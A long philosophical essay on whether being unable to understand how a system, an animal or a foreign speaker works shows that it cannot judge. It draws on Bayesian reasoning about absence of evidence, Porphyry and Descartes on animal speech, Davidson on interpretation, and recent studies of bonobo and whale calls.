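# Does failing to understand how a system works show that it cannot judge?

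## What the inference claims and when it has force

The inference from incomprehension to incapacity is the step from "I cannot see how this thing could think" to "it does not think". People have made this inference about animals, foreigners whose speech they could not follow, calculating machines and, in recent years, large language models. It is closely related to two textbook fallacies, the argument from ignorance and the argument from incredulity. People sometimes also reason in the opposite direction, concluding that only a mind could have produced a success that nobody can explain.

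The inference is that a system does not judge because nobody understands how it could. Since the premise is about the people looking at the system and the conclusion is about the system itself, the inference needs a linking premise, which usually goes unstated, that if the system could judge, we would understand how, or would notice. Adding this premise makes the argument valid by modus tollens (if A then B; not B; therefore not A). The argument then depends on whether the linking premise is true of the system in question.

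The inference assumes that if a system could judge, we would understand how it does so or at least notice that it can. The first claim is hard to believe as a general rule. People recognised good judgement in one another for millennia before anyone knew about neurons, and according to the parity argument, human brains are still opaque, so opacity alone cannot count against a machine. The second claim is more modest and sometimes plainly true, since someone who had kept a tortoise for thirty years, for example, would probably have noticed if it could do long division.

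"Does not judge" is also a weaker claim than "cannot judge". If a search finds no sign of judging, that is evidence about what the system does under the conditions of the search. Showing that nothing built that way could judge takes an argument about what judging requires.

### Three ways of failing to understand

Not understanding the output means being unable to make sense of what a system says or does. Someone who finds unfamiliar shorthand in a colleague's notebook knows how a pencil makes marks, but not what these marks mean. Not understanding the mechanism means being unable to say how the parts of a system produce what it does. Most people can read a pocket calculator's answer and check it on paper, but have no idea how the calculator works it out. Not seeing how it is possible means being unable to conceive how anything built that way could do the thing at all. A child who watches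 a ship being built may follow every step and still not see how so much steel could float, because the explanation is a principle about displaced water that no single steel plate shows.

These failures bear on judgement in different ways. An observer who cannot read the output cannot tell good answers from bad ones, and so loses the main way of testing for judgement. An observer who can read the output but does not understand the mechanism can still ask questions, vary them and mark the answers. Concluding that a system cannot judge because one cannot see how it could is what logic textbooks call an argument from incredulity, which treats a claim as false because one cannot imagine how it could be true. Such an argument can carry some weight. An engineer who cannot see how a proposed bridge could stand is worth listening to because she has tested her sense of what is possible against many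 designs that stood or fell, but nobody has comparable experience with unfamiliar kinds of mind.

As a working definition, to judge is to settle a question by weighing what bears on it, so that the answer would change if the relevant considerations changed. A magistrate who sets bail after looking at the defendant's past and ties to the town is judging if a different past would have led her to set a different sum, but she is not judging if she sets the same sum for everybody, however sensible it is. The definition is deliberately minimal, and an observer can test whether a system meets it by changing the considerations and watching the answer. Many philosophers require more. Some hold that to judge is to take something to be true, which only a conscious subject with a grasp of the concepts can do, and some add that a judge must be able to give reasons and answer for them. Others think that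 the right kind of dependence on reasons is enough, but they then have to say how much weighing is required. The usual counterexample is a thermostat, which responds to temperature but does not seem to judge. Someone with a demanding definition may deny that a system judges even if it passes every outward test, and that dispute is at least as much about the meaning of "judge" as about the system.

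Understanding a mechanism means being able to explain how its parts produce what it does, well enough to predict the effect of changing one of them. Philosophers disagree over whether this is simply knowledge of causes or a separate skill, and over whether a simplified model that is strictly false can provide it. A system is opaque if its observers cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can see every part. Opacity in this sense depends on the observer, so a car engine is opaque to a passenger but not to a mechanic. Some writers call a system opaque only if no human could follow it after any amount of study. A system that nobody can follow today may not be opaque in this much stronger sense.

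### The argument from ignorance

The term *argumentum ad ignorantiam* goes back to John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1690, where it had a narrower meaning than it has now. ICAR's *Argument From Ignorance* reproduces the passage, in which Locke describes a debater who demands that the opponent either accept the proof on offer or produce a better one. Locke answers that another man is not in the right "because I know not a better". Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam*, a teaching page, gives a modern example in which one speaker rejects the claim that a crewed flight to Mars is impractical and, when asked for a reason, replies, in effect, "prove me wrong". The demand Locke describes is regularly made in arguments about minds, most often by those who believe the system thinks. An example is "If it isn't thinking, tell me how it gets the answers right." A sceptic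 who has no explanation is not obliged to give in.

The term "argument from ignorance" now refers to the wider pattern of concluding that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or the reverse. The stock example is "Nobody has proved that there are no ghosts, so there are ghosts." A Lander University page also includes an example about minds, an argument that frogs feel no pain, which is answered there with evidence of frogs' pain receptors and neural pathways.

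People often reason from missing evidence, and they are often right to. A passenger who does not find Hatfield among the stops in the timetable concludes that the train does not stop there. Pharmacologists who find no sign of harm in a large trial conclude that the drug is probably safe. If a drug harmed one patient in a thousand, a trial of ten patients would have about a 1% chance of including even one such case, while a trial of ten thousand would almost certainly include several. A report of no harm is therefore strong evidence of safety only when it comes from the larger trial. The trials differ in detection power, which is the chance that a search finds the thing sought when it is there. A search can also produce a false positive, which means it reports the thing sought when it is not there.

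### Sober on absence of evidence

Scientists like to repeat the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but it is false as it stands. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, has assessed it with the Law of Likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. It follows that if finding something would have favoured a hypothesis, not finding it must count against that hypothesis to some degree. The online essay collection Read the Sequences explains why using a single hypothesis. The hypothesis's present probability is a weighted average of its probability if the thing is found and its probability if it is not, so if one of these is higher than the present probability, the other must be lower.

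Failing to find evidence for a hypothesis can count only slightly against it, as Sober's leading example shows. Biologists who find a fossil intermediate between two living species have evidence that the species share an ancestor. Suppose, for illustration, that intermediates certainly lived if the species share an ancestor, that there is a 50% chance they lived if the species don't, and that any intermediates that lived have a 1% chance of being found as fossils. Finding one is then twice as probable under common ancestry (1% against 0.5%). Finding none has a probability of 99% under common ancestry and 99.5% under separate ancestry, a ratio of 0.995. It is therefore almost no evidence against common ancestry, even though a find from the same search would have been informative evidence for it.

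Sober also discusses a fishing story that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. A net with a coarse mesh brings up only large fish. This catch is just as probable if half the fish in the lake are small as if none are, because small fish would slip through the net. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the catch is no evidence about whether the lake has small fish.

He also points out that a person who fails to observe one thing has usually observed something else, and should reason from the fuller description. This applies directly to opaque systems. Suppose an inspector opens a machine to look for signs of reasoning. If she finds a tangle she cannot follow, she has only failed to find those signs. If she finds a table with every question already paired with its answer, she has learned how the machine works, and it would be a mistake to record only that she found no reasoning. Many arguments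 that look like appeals to ignorance ("it is only doing such and such") are really claims to know the mechanism. Whether they succeed depends on whether the description is correct and rules out judgement.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks a system is as likely as not to judge, and then learns that nobody understands its mechanism. By Bayes's theorem, her new odds are her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that nobody understands the mechanism if the system judges, divided by the same probability if the system does not judge. If the system is so complicated that both probabilities are 95%, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 50%.

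Suppose she then runs a search, varying the considerations that ought to matter and checking whether the answers change accordingly. The search has an 80% chance of detecting judgment if the system judges and a 10% chance of a false positive if it does not. The chance of finding nothing is therefore 20% if the system judges and 90% if it does not. If she starts with a 50% chance that the system judges and the search finds nothing, that chance falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 18%. If the search had only a 15% chance of detecting judgment, with the same false positive rate, the chance would fall only to about 49%.

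| What the observer learns | Probability if the system judges | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it judges, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands the mechanism | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| Strong search (80% power) finds nothing | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | about 18% |
| Weak search (15% power) finds nothing | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | about 49% |
| Strong search finds something | 80% | 10% | 8 | about 89% |
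| Weak search finds something | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 60% |

The conclusion also depends on how likely the observer thought it was, before the search, that the system judges. An observer who began at 90% and saw the strong search fail would still be at about 67%, and one who began at 10% would drop to between 2% and 3%. Both have reasoned correctly. A probable version of the linking premise ("if it judged, we would probably notice") therefore does not by itself show that the system probably does not judge.

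Many weak searches can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. Fifty that all find nothing would then bring the 50% down to about 5%. If all fifty tend to miss the same things, like fifty hauls with the same net, they provide little more evidence than one.

Failing to understand how a system works can also be slight evidence that it judges. Very simple devices rarely judge and rarely baffle people, so among systems in general, people may be baffled by 95% of those that judge and only 70% of those that do not. On those figures, bafflement would raise an estimate of 50% to about 58%. Incomprehension alone gives no more support than this to the mirror-image argument that a system must have a mind because nobody can explain it. Being unable to understand a system's output may instead be evidence that it does not judge. If a system claims to answer questions in plain English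 about matters its readers know well, an unintelligible reply is more likely to come from a system that does not judge than from one that does.

In practice, an observer isn't given these figures. A doctor knows the detection power of a blood test because other people have run it on patients whose disease they had established by other means. To learn how well a search detects judgement in an unfamiliar system, an observer has to try it on a system whose workings she already knows, and then hope that the two systems are similar enough for the result to carry over.

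### Wykstra's condition

Philosophers of religion have debated the linking premise in another setting. William Rowe argued that some suffering serves no purpose that anybody can find, that it therefore probably serves none, and that this is strong evidence against the existence of God. Stephen Wykstra replied with a test he called CORNEA, the condition of reasonable epistemic access. Roughly, a person may say "it appears that there is none" only if it is reasonable for her to believe that, given her faculties and how she has used them, things would probably look different to her if there were one. As McBrayer explains in *Evidential Arguments from Evil and the "Seeability" of Compensating Goods*, Wykstra uses this test against Rowe by arguing that goods that might compensate for the suffering need not be ones that humans could see.

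Reasoning that fails the test is called a "noseeum inference", after tiny biting insects of the American Midwest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains that campers never seem to find these insects in the tent, even when they know they are there. A camper who looks into a small tent and sees no St Bernard may conclude that none is there, but she may conclude very little from seeing no noseeums.

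For opaque systems, the condition depends on what an observer would have seen if the system did judge. Someone who looks at a list of a neural network's numerical weights and sees no judgement fails the condition, because nobody has any reason to think judgement would be visible there. Someone who has asked a system a thousand carefully varied questions and found that the answers never follow the considerations has a much stronger case, closer to that of the camper looking for the dog.

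*Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009) argues that the condition is false because it rules out too much. Evidence from past experience often fails to track the fact it supports. A person who has seen the sun rise every day of her life has excellent evidence that it will rise tomorrow, but those earlier mornings would have looked the same even if it were not going to. Wykstra's defenders have replied by restating the condition in terms of conditional probability, so that it concerns how probable the observation is under each hypothesis, not what would have happened if things had been different. This version is close to Sober's test, and it seems better for opaque systems too. There is no clear answer to what a network would have looked like if it had been a judge, because it might have been one in so many ways.

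In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer draws on geology to attack the view that absence counts as evidence only where a find is highly expected. Scientists who study the deep past seldom have high expectations of finding anything, yet they still argue from absence. Brewer thinks they are entitled to, because doing so gives them a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the one in question. This is an objection to any rule that sets a high threshold, but a weaker one to the likelihood ratio, which needs no threshold and assigns a small weight to a small difference. Brewer's suggestion is useful for opaque systems, because "We found no sign of judgement" may be poor evidence and still a good reason to ask whether the instruments could have detected a sign.

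### How people rate such arguments

Ordinary readers seem to grasp some of this. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that the textbook examples are weak instances of a legitimate kind of argument. They tested this with short invented dialogues on two topics, one of them a drug's side effects. Participants found "it is toxic, because tests showed a toxic effect" more convincing than "it is not toxic, because tests showed none". They also found fifty studies more convincing than one, and took into account how strongly the listener in the dialogue already believed the conclusion.

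That experiment used only two topics and a blunt contrast between one study and fifty, so its result was open to doubt. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) reports two further experiments at Cardiff University. In the first, 73 students and staff read dialogues on public transport, cloning, environmental law and language acquisition, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. The dialogues varied in whether the claim was positive or negative, how firmly the listener already believed it, and how reliable the source was (for transport, a research body or passers-by in a television street interview). Ratings averaged 4.53 for positive arguments and 4.27 for negative ones, 4.47 for firmer prior belief and 4.32 for weaker, and 5.58 for the more reliable source and 3.21 for the less reliable one. All three differences were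 statistically significant, but the difference between sources was about nine times as large as the difference between positive and negative arguments.

The second experiment tested the ghost argument, which moves from "nobody has shown that it does not exist" to "it exists". Hahn and colleagues observe that even this form can be sound. If the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith has not said he isn't coming, we can conclude that he is coming if everybody has replied, but not if nobody has. The argument's strength depends on how complete the record is, which they call epistemic closure. They gave 72 undergraduates arguments from a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. Each argument had four forms, and each participant saw one form per topic. Ghost arguments averaged 3.36. They scored lower than the ordinary "no record of it, so it isn't there"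 for two topics and higher for the library catalogue (6.16 against 4.0), and there was no significant difference for the newspaper archive.

The experiments support the view that people treat missing evidence as a matter of degree. The better evidence for this is that ratings varied between topics while the form of words stayed fixed. The ghost form also scored significantly above zero, but that proves little, because almost any set of answers would do so on a scale that starts at zero. The participants, mostly young women at one university, rated what somebody ought to believe about trains and treaties, and none of the topics concerned a mind. The experiments therefore do not show that people would estimate detection power sensibly when looking for judgement.

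Hahn and colleagues also reject the common view that the ghost argument fails because it shifts the burden of proof. Negative evidence is sometimes a good reason, and anyone who offers a good reason has met the burden, so the complaint already assumes that the reason is bad. They think the argument is weak because nobody has a test that would detect ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. Likewise, when each side of a debate says the burden is on the other, as happens with machines, the useful question is what the tests could have detected.

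### Losing a reason and gaining a contrary one

Even good criticism of a claim that a system can judge may prove less than the critic thinks. The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, which is something that spoils a reason for belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the reason and the belief. For example, if a vase looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the vase removes that support, but it does not show that the vase is some other colour, since red vases also look red under red lamps. McGrath makes the general point in *Undercutting Defeat* that the ground for the belief is still there but no longer justifies it.

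Suppose that a system answers a set of hard questions correctly, and that this would happen 90% of the time if it judged and 30% of the time if it did not. An observer who thought it 50% likely that the system judges raises her estimate to 75%. Then she discovers that the answers were in its memory all along. With the answers stored, it was almost certain to succeed whether or not it judged, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and her estimate returns to 50%. The discovery removes her reason for raising the estimate, but doesn't push it below 50%, as it would have if a search likely to detect judgment had found none. The famous example is Clever Hans, a horse whose correct sums turned out to depend on cues from his questioners. People who cite him often treat the loss of a reason to believe something as if it were a disproof.

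Philosophers dispute how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has argued that evidence undercuts a belief only in combination with a further belief about what the first one rests on. Learning about the red lamp would then not undercut the belief of someone who thought the vase was red because the potter said so. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this along with Sturgeon's other objections to Pollock. Whichever of them is right, the dispute raises a question that arguments about opaque systems tend to skip, namely what a person's belief that the system judges rests on. Learning that an examination was rigged does not undercut a belief based on years of working with the system on problems that nobody had solved before.

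When no reason remains to think that a system judges, and there is no reason to think that it does not, the fitting attitude is suspended judgement. This differs from denial, although "I don't think it judges" can express either. An observer who puts the probability that the system judges at 50% has no view, while one who puts it at 18% leans firmly towards denial and can point to a search that found no sign of judgement but probably would have if the system judged. Suspending judgement does not commit anyone to trusting the system in the meantime. If nobody knows whether an opaque program weighs the right things, a hospital has sufficient grounds to refuse to let it decide who gets a bed, without having to claim that it weighs nothing.

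## Speech the hearer cannot understand: animals and foreigners

Greek writers often likened foreign speech to the noise of birds. Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BCE, reports a legend that a black dove with a human voice founded the oracle of Zeus at Dodona. He thinks the founder was really an Egyptian woman whom the local people called a dove because her speech sounded to them like a bird's. By his account, once she had learned enough Greek for them to understand her, they said the dove had acquired a human voice, though she presumably had just as much to say before. Later philosophers asked whether people make the same mistake about real birds and other animals.

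### The Stoic denial

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BCE, held that humans and gods have reason and other animals have none. Their word for it, *logos*, means both reason and speech. They divided it into internal *logos*, the thinking in the soul, and expressive *logos*, the voice that makes the thinking known.

The Stoics' denial that animals really talk did not depend on finding their noises unintelligible. The classicist Press (2020), in *Justice Purity Piety*, cites a report by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptical philosopher of about 200 CE, that the Stoics granted articulate sounds to ravens, parrots and jays and denied only that any internal speech lay behind them. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, compared ravens to children saying their first words. He thought that both only "quasi-talk", and that their words are no more words than a likeness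 of a man is a man. Someone who really talks knowingly puts each word in its place. Diogenes of Babylon, a later head, described an animal's voice as air struck by an impulse, whereas a human voice comes from reason and reaches maturity at fourteen. So even if a listener recognises every word a parrot utters, a Stoic will still deny that the parrot means any of them. That claim is about how the sound is produced, and it could be right.

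When an animal appeared to remember something or to be angry, the Stoics said that it "as it were" remembered or was angry. If they can redescribe every apparently thoughtful act in this way, nothing an animal does can count against their theory that animals lack reason. Plutarch, an essayist of the first and second centuries CE, complained that they might as well say that animals only "as it were" see and hear.

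The Stoics also had a practical motive for denying that animals have reason, since they held that justice extends only to rational beings. Sirkel (2021) explains in *Porphyry on Justice towards Animals* that they argued human life depends on using animals for work and food, so if justice extended to animals, people would have to live unjustly or give up their way of life. The difficulty of that choice is not evidence that animals lack reason.

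### Porphyry's reply

The fullest surviving ancient reply is in *On abstinence from animal food*, which the Platonist philosopher Porphyry wrote around 270 CE to win a lapsed friend back to vegetarianism. In Book 3 he starts with expressive *logos*, which he defines as voice that signifies what goes on in the soul. Animals with voices seem to have it, and he argues that it does not matter whether we understand them. Greeks do not understand Indians, and people brought up in Attica do not understand Scythians, Thracians or Syrians, whose speech sounds to them like the clangour of cranes. They hear a foreign language as a single sound of varying length, although its speakers hear great differences in it. He adds that if failing to understand animals showed that they were irrational, crows could conclude the same about humans, because human voices convey nothing to crows.

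The Scythians are a counterexample to the linking premise. If a Greek could understand every rational speaker, Scythians would not be rational, and both sides agreed that they were. The argument works against anyone who denies reason to animals because their noises are unintelligible, but it gives no reason to think that cranes are talking. Greeks had plenty of other grounds for thinking Scythians rational, since they were human, they traded and made treaties, and some people spoke both languages. Porphyry notices that animals have no such interpreters and says this is why we don't understand them, because no animal can tell us in our language what the others are saying. But after so many centuries of living with animals, the lack of interpreters could equally be a sign that animals have no speech to interpret.

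He therefore needs further evidence, and much of it is about the variety of animal sounds. Animals make one sound when they are frightened and different ones when they call their companions, summon their young to food, show affection or challenge a rival. The sounds vary so much that people who have spent their lives observing animals find it very hard to work out what they mean. Diviners who use ravens and crows distinguish a certain number of calls and give up on the rest.

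People who live with animals do understand some of their sounds. A hunter can tell from his dog's barking whether it is looking for a hare, has found one, is chasing it, has caught it or has lost the scent, and a cowherd knows from the lowing whether a cow is hungry, tired or searching for her calf. Animals in turn respond differently to a voice that is angry, coaxing or calling them. Porphyry kept a tame partridge at Carthage that answered him only when he spoke to it, with a sound unlike the one partridges use among themselves.

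The hunter's evidence is good, because he has checked his reading of the barks against the hare hundreds of times. It shows that barks carry information, but not that the dog has judged anything, since smoke also carries information about a fire. The partridge's answers are more relevant, because they depended on whether somebody had spoken, but this is one bird, remembered fondly by its owner. Porphyry also repeats a good deal of hearsay. He mentions an Indian hyena that calls people out of their houses by imitating a friend's voice, and a slave boy who understood birds until his mother, afraid that somebody would send him to the emperor as a gift, poured urine into his ear while he slept. Porphyry half expects the reader not to believe such stories.

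A better example came from the Stoics themselves. A dog tracking its quarry reaches a point where three roads lead on. It finds no scent on two of them and takes the third, as if it had reasoned that the quarry went one of three ways and did not go either of the first two. In Sextus's version, the dog takes the third road without sniffing it. This matters because a dog that sniffed all three would only be following the scent. One could test whether the dog judges by laying the scent on different roads and seeing whether its choice changes, but no ancient author reports having tried this. Under the rule now known as Morgan's canon, an observer would also prefer a simpler explanation if one fitted, such as a habit of running on after two failures.

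Porphyry also considers cases in which people can see what animals achieve but not how they do it. He says we should not call animals irrational just because we cannot penetrate the reasoning behind their works. He compares them to the sun, whose mind nobody can penetrate either, but whose works persuade people that it is a rational being. The comparison weakens his argument, because the sun has no mind. Many ancient philosophers credited it with intellect because its regular course was impressive and nobody could then explain it. Porphyry also observes that nobody can prove that animals do not deliberate. By itself this would be an argument from ignorance in the animals' favour, but he immediately goes on to claim that detailed studies of animals show that they do deliberate.

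### Whether Porphyry meant it

Book 3 announces a proof that every soul with perception and memory is rational, and most scholars have taken this to be Porphyry's own view. G. Fay Edwards has argued in several essays that he is only showing the Stoics what follows from their own theory. As Sirkel sets out the case, the Stoics counted perception, memory and emotion in a rational soul as rational capacities, so an opponent who finds the same capacities in animals can claim, by Stoic standards, to have found reason. Edwards thinks that Porphyry, as a Platonist, had a higher standard and tied reason to knowledge of the forms, the perfect natures that the things we perceive resemble only imperfectly. In his works on logic, Porphyry also uses "rational" to distinguish humans from other animals.

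Sirkel agrees with part of this. She thinks Porphyry rejected the Stoic view that justice depends on reason, so his case against eating animals did not require them to be rational. But he also says that animals do have reason, and he accuses the Stoics of denying it out of self-love. If he had reserved reason for humans, the accusation would apply to him too. Sirkel resolves this by reading him as holding that reason comes in degrees. He writes that partridges do fly, even though hawks fly higher, and on her reading a philosopher contemplating the forms and an animal that perceives and remembers are at different points on one scale. She gives little weight to his works on logic, where he was explaining Aristotle to beginners and would naturally have used stock examples.

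Press disputes Edwards's reading of a sentence in Book 3 about people who believe that nothing has perception without also having some intelligence. Edwards takes these people to be Stoics, but Press points out that in the same sentence they believe that every animal naturally has some opinion and reasoning, which the Stoics denied. In *Living with justice* (2025), the most recent book on the subject, Tuominen also finds a real but modest commitment to animal reason, namely that animals have preconceptions, the seeds from which reason develops. On balance the text favours the view that he meant what he said, but it leaves unclear how much reason he attributed to animals. The argument about foreign speech does not depend on the answer, because someone can reject a bad reason for denying that animals think and still deny it on other grounds.

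### Sextus and Montaigne

Sextus used the comparison with foreigners before Porphyry did, to support a weaker conclusion. In a passage that Press translates, he says it is not at all unlikely that the "so-called irrational" animals converse and we fail to understand them, just as we do not understand foreigners, whose speech all sounds alike to us. He wanted to show that humans have no right to prefer their own impressions of the world to those of other animals, and so to lead the reader to suspend judgement about what things are really like. He was not trying to prove that animals talk. In the English translation of his work included in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, he explains that when a sceptic says "perhaps it is", the phrase includes "perhaps it is not". The comparison with foreigners can support little more than a "perhaps" of this kind about whether animals converse.

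In his *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (1580), Michel de Montaigne asks why the defect that prevents communication between animals and us should not be as much ours as theirs. He says that we understand a little of what animals mean and they understand about as much of what we mean, so if we think them beasts for this reason, they may think the same of us. He adds that our failure to understand them is not surprising, since we cannot understand the Basques either.

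When people and animals fail to understand each other, we can in principle test whether either is at fault. If two radios fail to connect, an engineer finds the faulty one by trying each with a third. Similarly, if animals communicate successfully with one another, and people do too, then neither is defective and the problem lies in the pairing. Evidence that animals respond to differences in one another's calls therefore supports this argument more than stories about animals that understand Greek do.

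### Descartes's answer

René Descartes answered this argument. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he says that we should not suppose, as some of the ancients did, that animals speak a language we don't understand. They have many organs that correspond to ours, so if they could speak to their own kind, they could also make us understand them. In a letter of November 1646 to the Marquess of Newcastle, which mentions Montaigne by name, he gives a different reason, that dogs and some other animals express their passions to us and so would also express their thoughts if they had any.

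Either reason would supply the linking premise that the inference needs, but both belong to a larger and better argument. Descartes held that the only outward behaviour that shows a body contains a thinking soul is the use of words or other signs that are relevant to the topic and do not merely express a passion. He could imagine a machine that cried out when somebody touched it in a certain place, but not one that arranged its words to answer whatever people said to it. He thought that even very stupid people can do this and that people born deaf invent signs to do it, whereas magpies and parrots can pronounce words but never use them to say what they think. On his account, a magpie says good day to its mistress because it has learned to hope for a treat. Descartes's evidence is that the birds do not fit their words to the topic. The words themselves are intelligible, so the argument does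 not depend on a failure to understand the birds.

The sentence about passions is meant more narrowly to rule out thoughts that animals share only among themselves. It fails because someone can show strangers his passions without also showing them his thoughts. Without an interpreter, a Greek can see that a Scythian is grieving or furious, but not what he thinks about the price of grain. Passions show in the face and the tone of voice, while expressing an opinion on a particular topic usually requires signs that the hearer has to learn.

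Descartes could answer that a Scythian who wanted to trade would find some way to make himself understood, if only by pointing and miming. His argument would then rest on the premise that an animal with thoughts to share, living long enough among people who took an interest in it, would have conveyed some of them. This is plausible for dogs. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people would by now have picked up something of a dog language if there were one. Their failure to do so then reduces an even chance that dogs have a language to about 9%. The premise is not plausible at all for sperm whales. Thomas Beale, a surgeon who sailed with whaling ships, described the sperm whale in 1839 as one of the most noiseless of marine animals, and scientists first reported its underwater clicks in 1957. People who could not hear the whales would have found no language whether or not there was one, so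 their failure does not lower an even chance that sperm whales have one.

The honeybee is a more direct counterexample. A forager that has found food returns to the hive and dances on the comb, and the angle and duration of its run indicate to other bees the direction and distance of the food. Beekeepers could see these dances for centuries before Karl von Frisch worked out the code in the 1940s. The dance may involve no thought, but it shows that animals can pass detailed information to one another about something other than their passions, even when the people watching understand none of it.

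Descartes later claimed less than he had in the *Discourse*. At the end of the letter to Newcastle, he granted that someone might conjecture that animals have less perfect thoughts than ours, because their organs resemble ours. His only reply was that they would then have immortal souls, which he found hard to believe of oysters and sponges. In 1649 he wrote to the English philosopher Henry More that nobody can prove that animals think, but that he did not believe anybody could prove that they don't, because the human mind does not reach into their hearts.

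### Davidson on interpretation

The twentieth-century American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the inference its strongest support, without assuming that animals would try to communicate with us. His argument begins with an interpreter who has to understand a stranger's language without a dictionary. Suppose the stranger makes a certain sound whenever it rains. To take the sound to mean "it is raining", the interpreter has to assume that the stranger believes it is raining, but her best evidence of what he believes is what he says. She has to work out both his beliefs and his meanings from the same observations.

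Davidson's solution is called the principle of charity. To work out what a stranger's words mean, the interpreter assumes that the stranger is consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, right about most things. Davidson thought the interpreter had no alternative, because a belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs. Someone who believes that a cloud is passing in front of the sun must also believe a good deal about clouds and the sun. If most of those other beliefs were missing or absurd, nothing would make this one a belief about the sun.

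In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson concludes that if we cannot interpret a creature's utterances and other behaviour as revealing beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our own standards, we have no reason to count it as rational, as having beliefs or as saying anything. He goes further in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), where he suggests that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity in our language is also evidence that it is not speech. Both claims rest on the view that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything that a speaker means and believes.

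*Rational Animals* (1982) applies a related argument to creatures without language. A dog chases a cat, which swerves and runs up a maple, and the dog barks at the foot of an oak. We would naturally say the dog believes the cat went up the oak. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight and the one the cat climbed last time, and nothing in the dog's behaviour settles which of these descriptions belongs in its belief. Davidson also argues that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, which includes grasping the difference between thinking something and being right about it. He thinks creatures acquire this concept by talking to one another. He admits he doesn't know how to show that this is the only way, but says he has no idea how else it could happen. So this last step depends on not seeing how a creature without language could have the concept. Other philosophers reject the earlier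 step, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and say a dog can be wrong about the cat without understanding what being wrong is.

Davidson's argument from interpretation does not share this weakness, but it covers only speech that nobody could ever interpret, and the failure of every attempt so far does not show that interpretation is impossible. In 1900, archaeologists on Crete began digging up clay tablets in a script called Linear B. Nobody could read them until 1952, when Michael Ventris recognised that the language was an early form of Greek. Scholars still cannot read Linear A, an older script from the same island, but they do not conclude that its scribes wrote nothing meaningful.

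Davidson might reply that archaeologists know that people wrote the tablets, whereas nothing shows that an unreadable noise from an unfamiliar creature is speech. Yet observers can have good evidence that signals convey something well before they know what. In the Second World War, British analysts who could not decipher a German radio message could often tell from its timing, length and call signs which units were in contact and whether an operation was likely. Similarly, a biologist might find that an animal's calls vary with its circumstances and that hearers respond accordingly. Davidson could call this the beginning of an interpretation, and that seems fair. But then interpretation is a matter of degree, and the creature is no longer one that nobody can interpret.

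### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), argues that what exists is not limited to what we could understand. He imagines people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. They could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem, although other people do. If they were the only people in existence, the truths beyond their grasp would still be truths, and if one of them speculated that the world contained things none of them could ever conceive, he would be right. Nagel sees no reason why ordinary adults should not stand in the same relation to some other possible kind of mind. If they do, other beings could think thoughts that no human could ever interpret.

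A defender of Davidson can reply that nine-year-olds who lived among physicists would understand them very well when they asked for the salt. It is easy to imagine a mind that goes beyond ours in some subjects, but much harder to imagine one we could not understand at all. Nagel's example shows that an interpretation may fail because of the interpreter's own limits, however long she keeps trying, but it does not show that a wholly unintelligible mind is possible. Much of what Davidson says about reasons can still be true. If we cannot understand a creature at all, we have no grounds for crediting it with beliefs, but concluding that it has none again requires the linking premise.

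### Decoding animal calls

In *Extensive compositionality in bonobos*, published in *Science* in April 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend tried to work out what bonobos mean by their calls. They analysed about 700 recordings of wild bonobos in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each call they noted more than 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened afterwards. They then mapped the calls by adapting a method that linguists use to infer the meaning of words from their contexts. The more similar the situations in which bonobos make two calls, the closer together those calls lie on the map.

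The researchers asked whether the meaning of a combination of calls depends on the meanings of its parts. In human language, the simple way to combine meanings is to add them together, so a blond dancer is someone who is blond and is a dancer. In the more complicated way, one part modifies the other. A bad dancer need not be a bad person, because "bad" modifies "dancer". The researchers found four combinations of calls whose meaning seemed to derive from their parts, and in three of them one call appeared to modify the other. Earlier studies had suggested that animals lacked this more complicated kind of combination.

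The map records the situations in which bonobos call, which is only indirect evidence of what the calls mean. The researchers chose the 300 features, so the map omits anything they did not think of that matters to bonobos. They also did not play recordings back to see whether bonobos respond to a combination differently from its parts, which is the usual way to check that the animals themselves distinguish the two. Even if they do, a bonobo could combine calls according to a rule without deliberating. Descartes would probably have said that every call on the map expresses a passion.

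Research on sperm whales is at an earlier stage, and nobody yet knows whether their codas, the short bursts of clicks they exchange, mean anything. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (2024), Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from the eastern Caribbean. They found that the whales combine a limited set of rhythms and tempos with small changes in timing and an occasional extra click. To an untrained ear, a coda is one sound repeated at longer or shorter intervals, much as Porphyry says Scythian sounded to the Greeks. But whales calling together tend to match each other's small changes in timing, so the changes are probably not accidental.

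## Bats in the dark: a skill with no known mechanism

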